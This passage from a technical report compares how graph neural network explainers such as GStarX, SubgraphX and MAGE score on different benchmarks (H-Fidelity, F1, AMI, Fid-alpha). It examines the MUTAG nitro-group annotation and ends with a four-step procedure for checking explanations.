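The choice of yardstick can completely change how a method looks. Zhang and colleagues compared GStarX with other explainers using H-Fidelity, which adjusts Fidelity and Inverse Fidelity for Sparsity and takes their harmonic mean. They ran each method at eight Sparsity levels and reported the best result (higher is better):

| | SubgraphX | GraphSVX | GStarX |
|---|---|---|---|
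| BA-2Motifs | 0.605 | 0.502 | 0.582 |
| BACE | 0.552 | 0.507 | 0.593 |
| BBBP | 0.561 | 0.535 | 0.523 |
| Graph-SST2 | 0.549 | 0.505 | 0.552 |
| MUTAG | 0.525 | 0.521 | 0.617 |
| Graph-Twitter | 0.549 | 0.499 | 0.572 |
| Average | 0.557 | 0.511 | 0.573 |

GStarX came first on four of the six datasets and on average. Its average lead over SubgraphX is 0.016, but this falls to 0.001 without MUTAG, where SubgraphX can't return two separate nitro groups.

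Bui and colleagues compared explanations with known motifs instead. For graphs with one motif, they used the F1 score. For graphs that can have several, they used adjusted mutual information (AMI), which is 1 if the explainer separates the motifs correctly and about 0 if it does no better than chance:

| | Score | SubgraphX | SAME | GStarX | MAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | F1 | 0.620 | 0.630 | 0.180 | 0.858 |
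| BA-HouseGrid | F1 | 0.480 | 0.474 | 0.267 | 0.832 |
| MNIST75SP | F1 | 0.170 | 0.272 | 0.280 | 0.634 |
| Mutagenic | AMI | 0.595 | 0.480 | −0.018 | 1.000 |
| Benzene | AMI | 0.731 | 0.617 | 0.122 | 0.917 |

On BA-2Motifs, GStarX scored almost as high as SubgraphX in the first benchmark but much lower in the second. Picking five of the 25 nodes at random would give an expected F1 of 0.2, so GStarX's 0.180 is no better than guessing.

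Several differences between the benchmarks could contribute. Each team trained its own models. Both used GCNs on BA-2Motifs, but Bui and colleagues used GINs for the two molecular datasets in their table. Zhang and colleagues let each method use its best Sparsity level, whereas Bui and colleagues fixed the size of the explanation to that of the motif. Most importantly, H-Fidelity measures the explanation's effect on the model's output, while F1 measures how well the explanation matches the motif chosen by the dataset's designers. A model that distinguishes houses from cycles needs to detect only one of them and could use its absence to predict the other, so in half of the graphs even a perfect explanation might not match the motif.

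But this can't fully explain GStarX's poor result. SubgraphX and MAGE found much of the motif using only the same model's outputs, so the motif must affect those outputs. GStarX's sampling is a plausible cause, because on graphs of this size it never gives the model more than nine nodes at once.

On the two sentence datasets, which have no annotated answers, Bui and colleagues reported both ordinary Fidelity and Fid-alpha, with explanations limited to 30% of the words:

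| | SubgraphX | SAME | GStarX | GradCAM | MAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-SST2, Fidelity | 0.225 | 0.216 | 0.273 | 0.253 | 0.337 |
| Graph-SST2, Fid-alpha | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.161 | 0.169 | 0.200 |
| Graph-Twitter, Fidelity | 0.320 | 0.397 | 0.425 | 0.363 | 0.471 |
| Graph-Twitter, Fid-alpha | 0.238 | 0.293 | 0.276 | 0.268 | 0.317 |

GStarX beat SubgraphX on both datasets by both scores, which agrees with the results in the GStarX paper. After the correction for unfamiliar graphs, GStarX dropped out of second place on both datasets, while MAGE stayed first. GStarX therefore seems a reasonable choice for sentences, where the important words are scattered, and a poor one for finding a motif whose nodes belong together. Each team's method came first in that team's own benchmark.

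### Oxygen atoms and the chemists' answer

The two kinds of measure conflict most directly for the MUTAG molecule from the beginning of this report. GStarX selected only the oxygen atoms of the nitro groups. By the chemists' annotation, this explanation is incomplete, because it contains only two of the three atoms in each group, which gives an F1 of 0.8. Yet Zhang and colleagues found that it scored better than the complete groups on both Fidelity and Inverse Fidelity.

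The Inverse Fidelity result alone could be an artefact of running the model on loose atoms. The Fidelity result is more convincing because it comes from nearly complete molecules. Deleting only the oxygens lowered the probability more than deleting the whole nitro groups did, so the nitrogens left behind must have counted against the prediction. When only the nitro groups were present, including the nitrogens also lowered the probability, by 0.091. The two comparisons use very different inputs, so erratic outputs are unlikely to have produced the same sign in both.

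For this molecule and this model, the oxygens are probably the better explanation, although the nitro group may make more sense chemically. An in-distribution check would keep the molecule intact and change only the nitrogens' features to those of carbon. If the prediction stays the same or gets stronger, the model isn't relying on the nitrogens.

The annotation itself is also questionable. Zhang and colleagues reject carbon rings as an explanation because they occur in both mutagenic and non-mutagenic molecules in MUTAG. The dataset comes from a 1991 study of nitro compounds, so the same objection may apply to the nitro group. Low overlap with an annotation can mean that the explainer failed, the model learned something else, or the annotation is wrong.

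### A checking procedure

Four checks catch most of the problems above, and they take few model calls compared with estimating the Shapley values.

1. Report the game (players, masking and payoff) and the class. Di Mauro and colleagues recommend the same for Fidelity scores, and suggest repeating the test with another kind of removal if the question doesn't settle which one to use.
2. Report Fidelity and Inverse Fidelity together, along with Sparsity. Include the scores of a few random subgraphs of the same size, because a drop of 0.3 means little if random subgraphs cause the same drop. Add Fid-alpha if the masked graphs look unlike the training data.
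3. Report the standard errors of the best few candidates' scores, estimated from fresh samples. If the gap between the first two candidates is smaller than the error, show both.
4. Test for redundancy, inside the explanation and outside it. For the inside, remove each part from the explanation in turn and see whether the payoff of the rest falls. For the outside, delete the whole explanation from the graph. If much of the prediction survives, run the selection again on what is left.

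In the duplicate example, $c$ and $c'$ fail the inside test because dropping either leaves the payoff at 0.6. The better explanation, $c$ and $d$, passes, but deleting it from the graph leaves a payoff of 0.6, and a second search finds $c'$. In the running example, the outside test shows that $c$ is not necessary, and a second search finds the backup pair $a$ and $b$, which the chemist should see alongside $c$.
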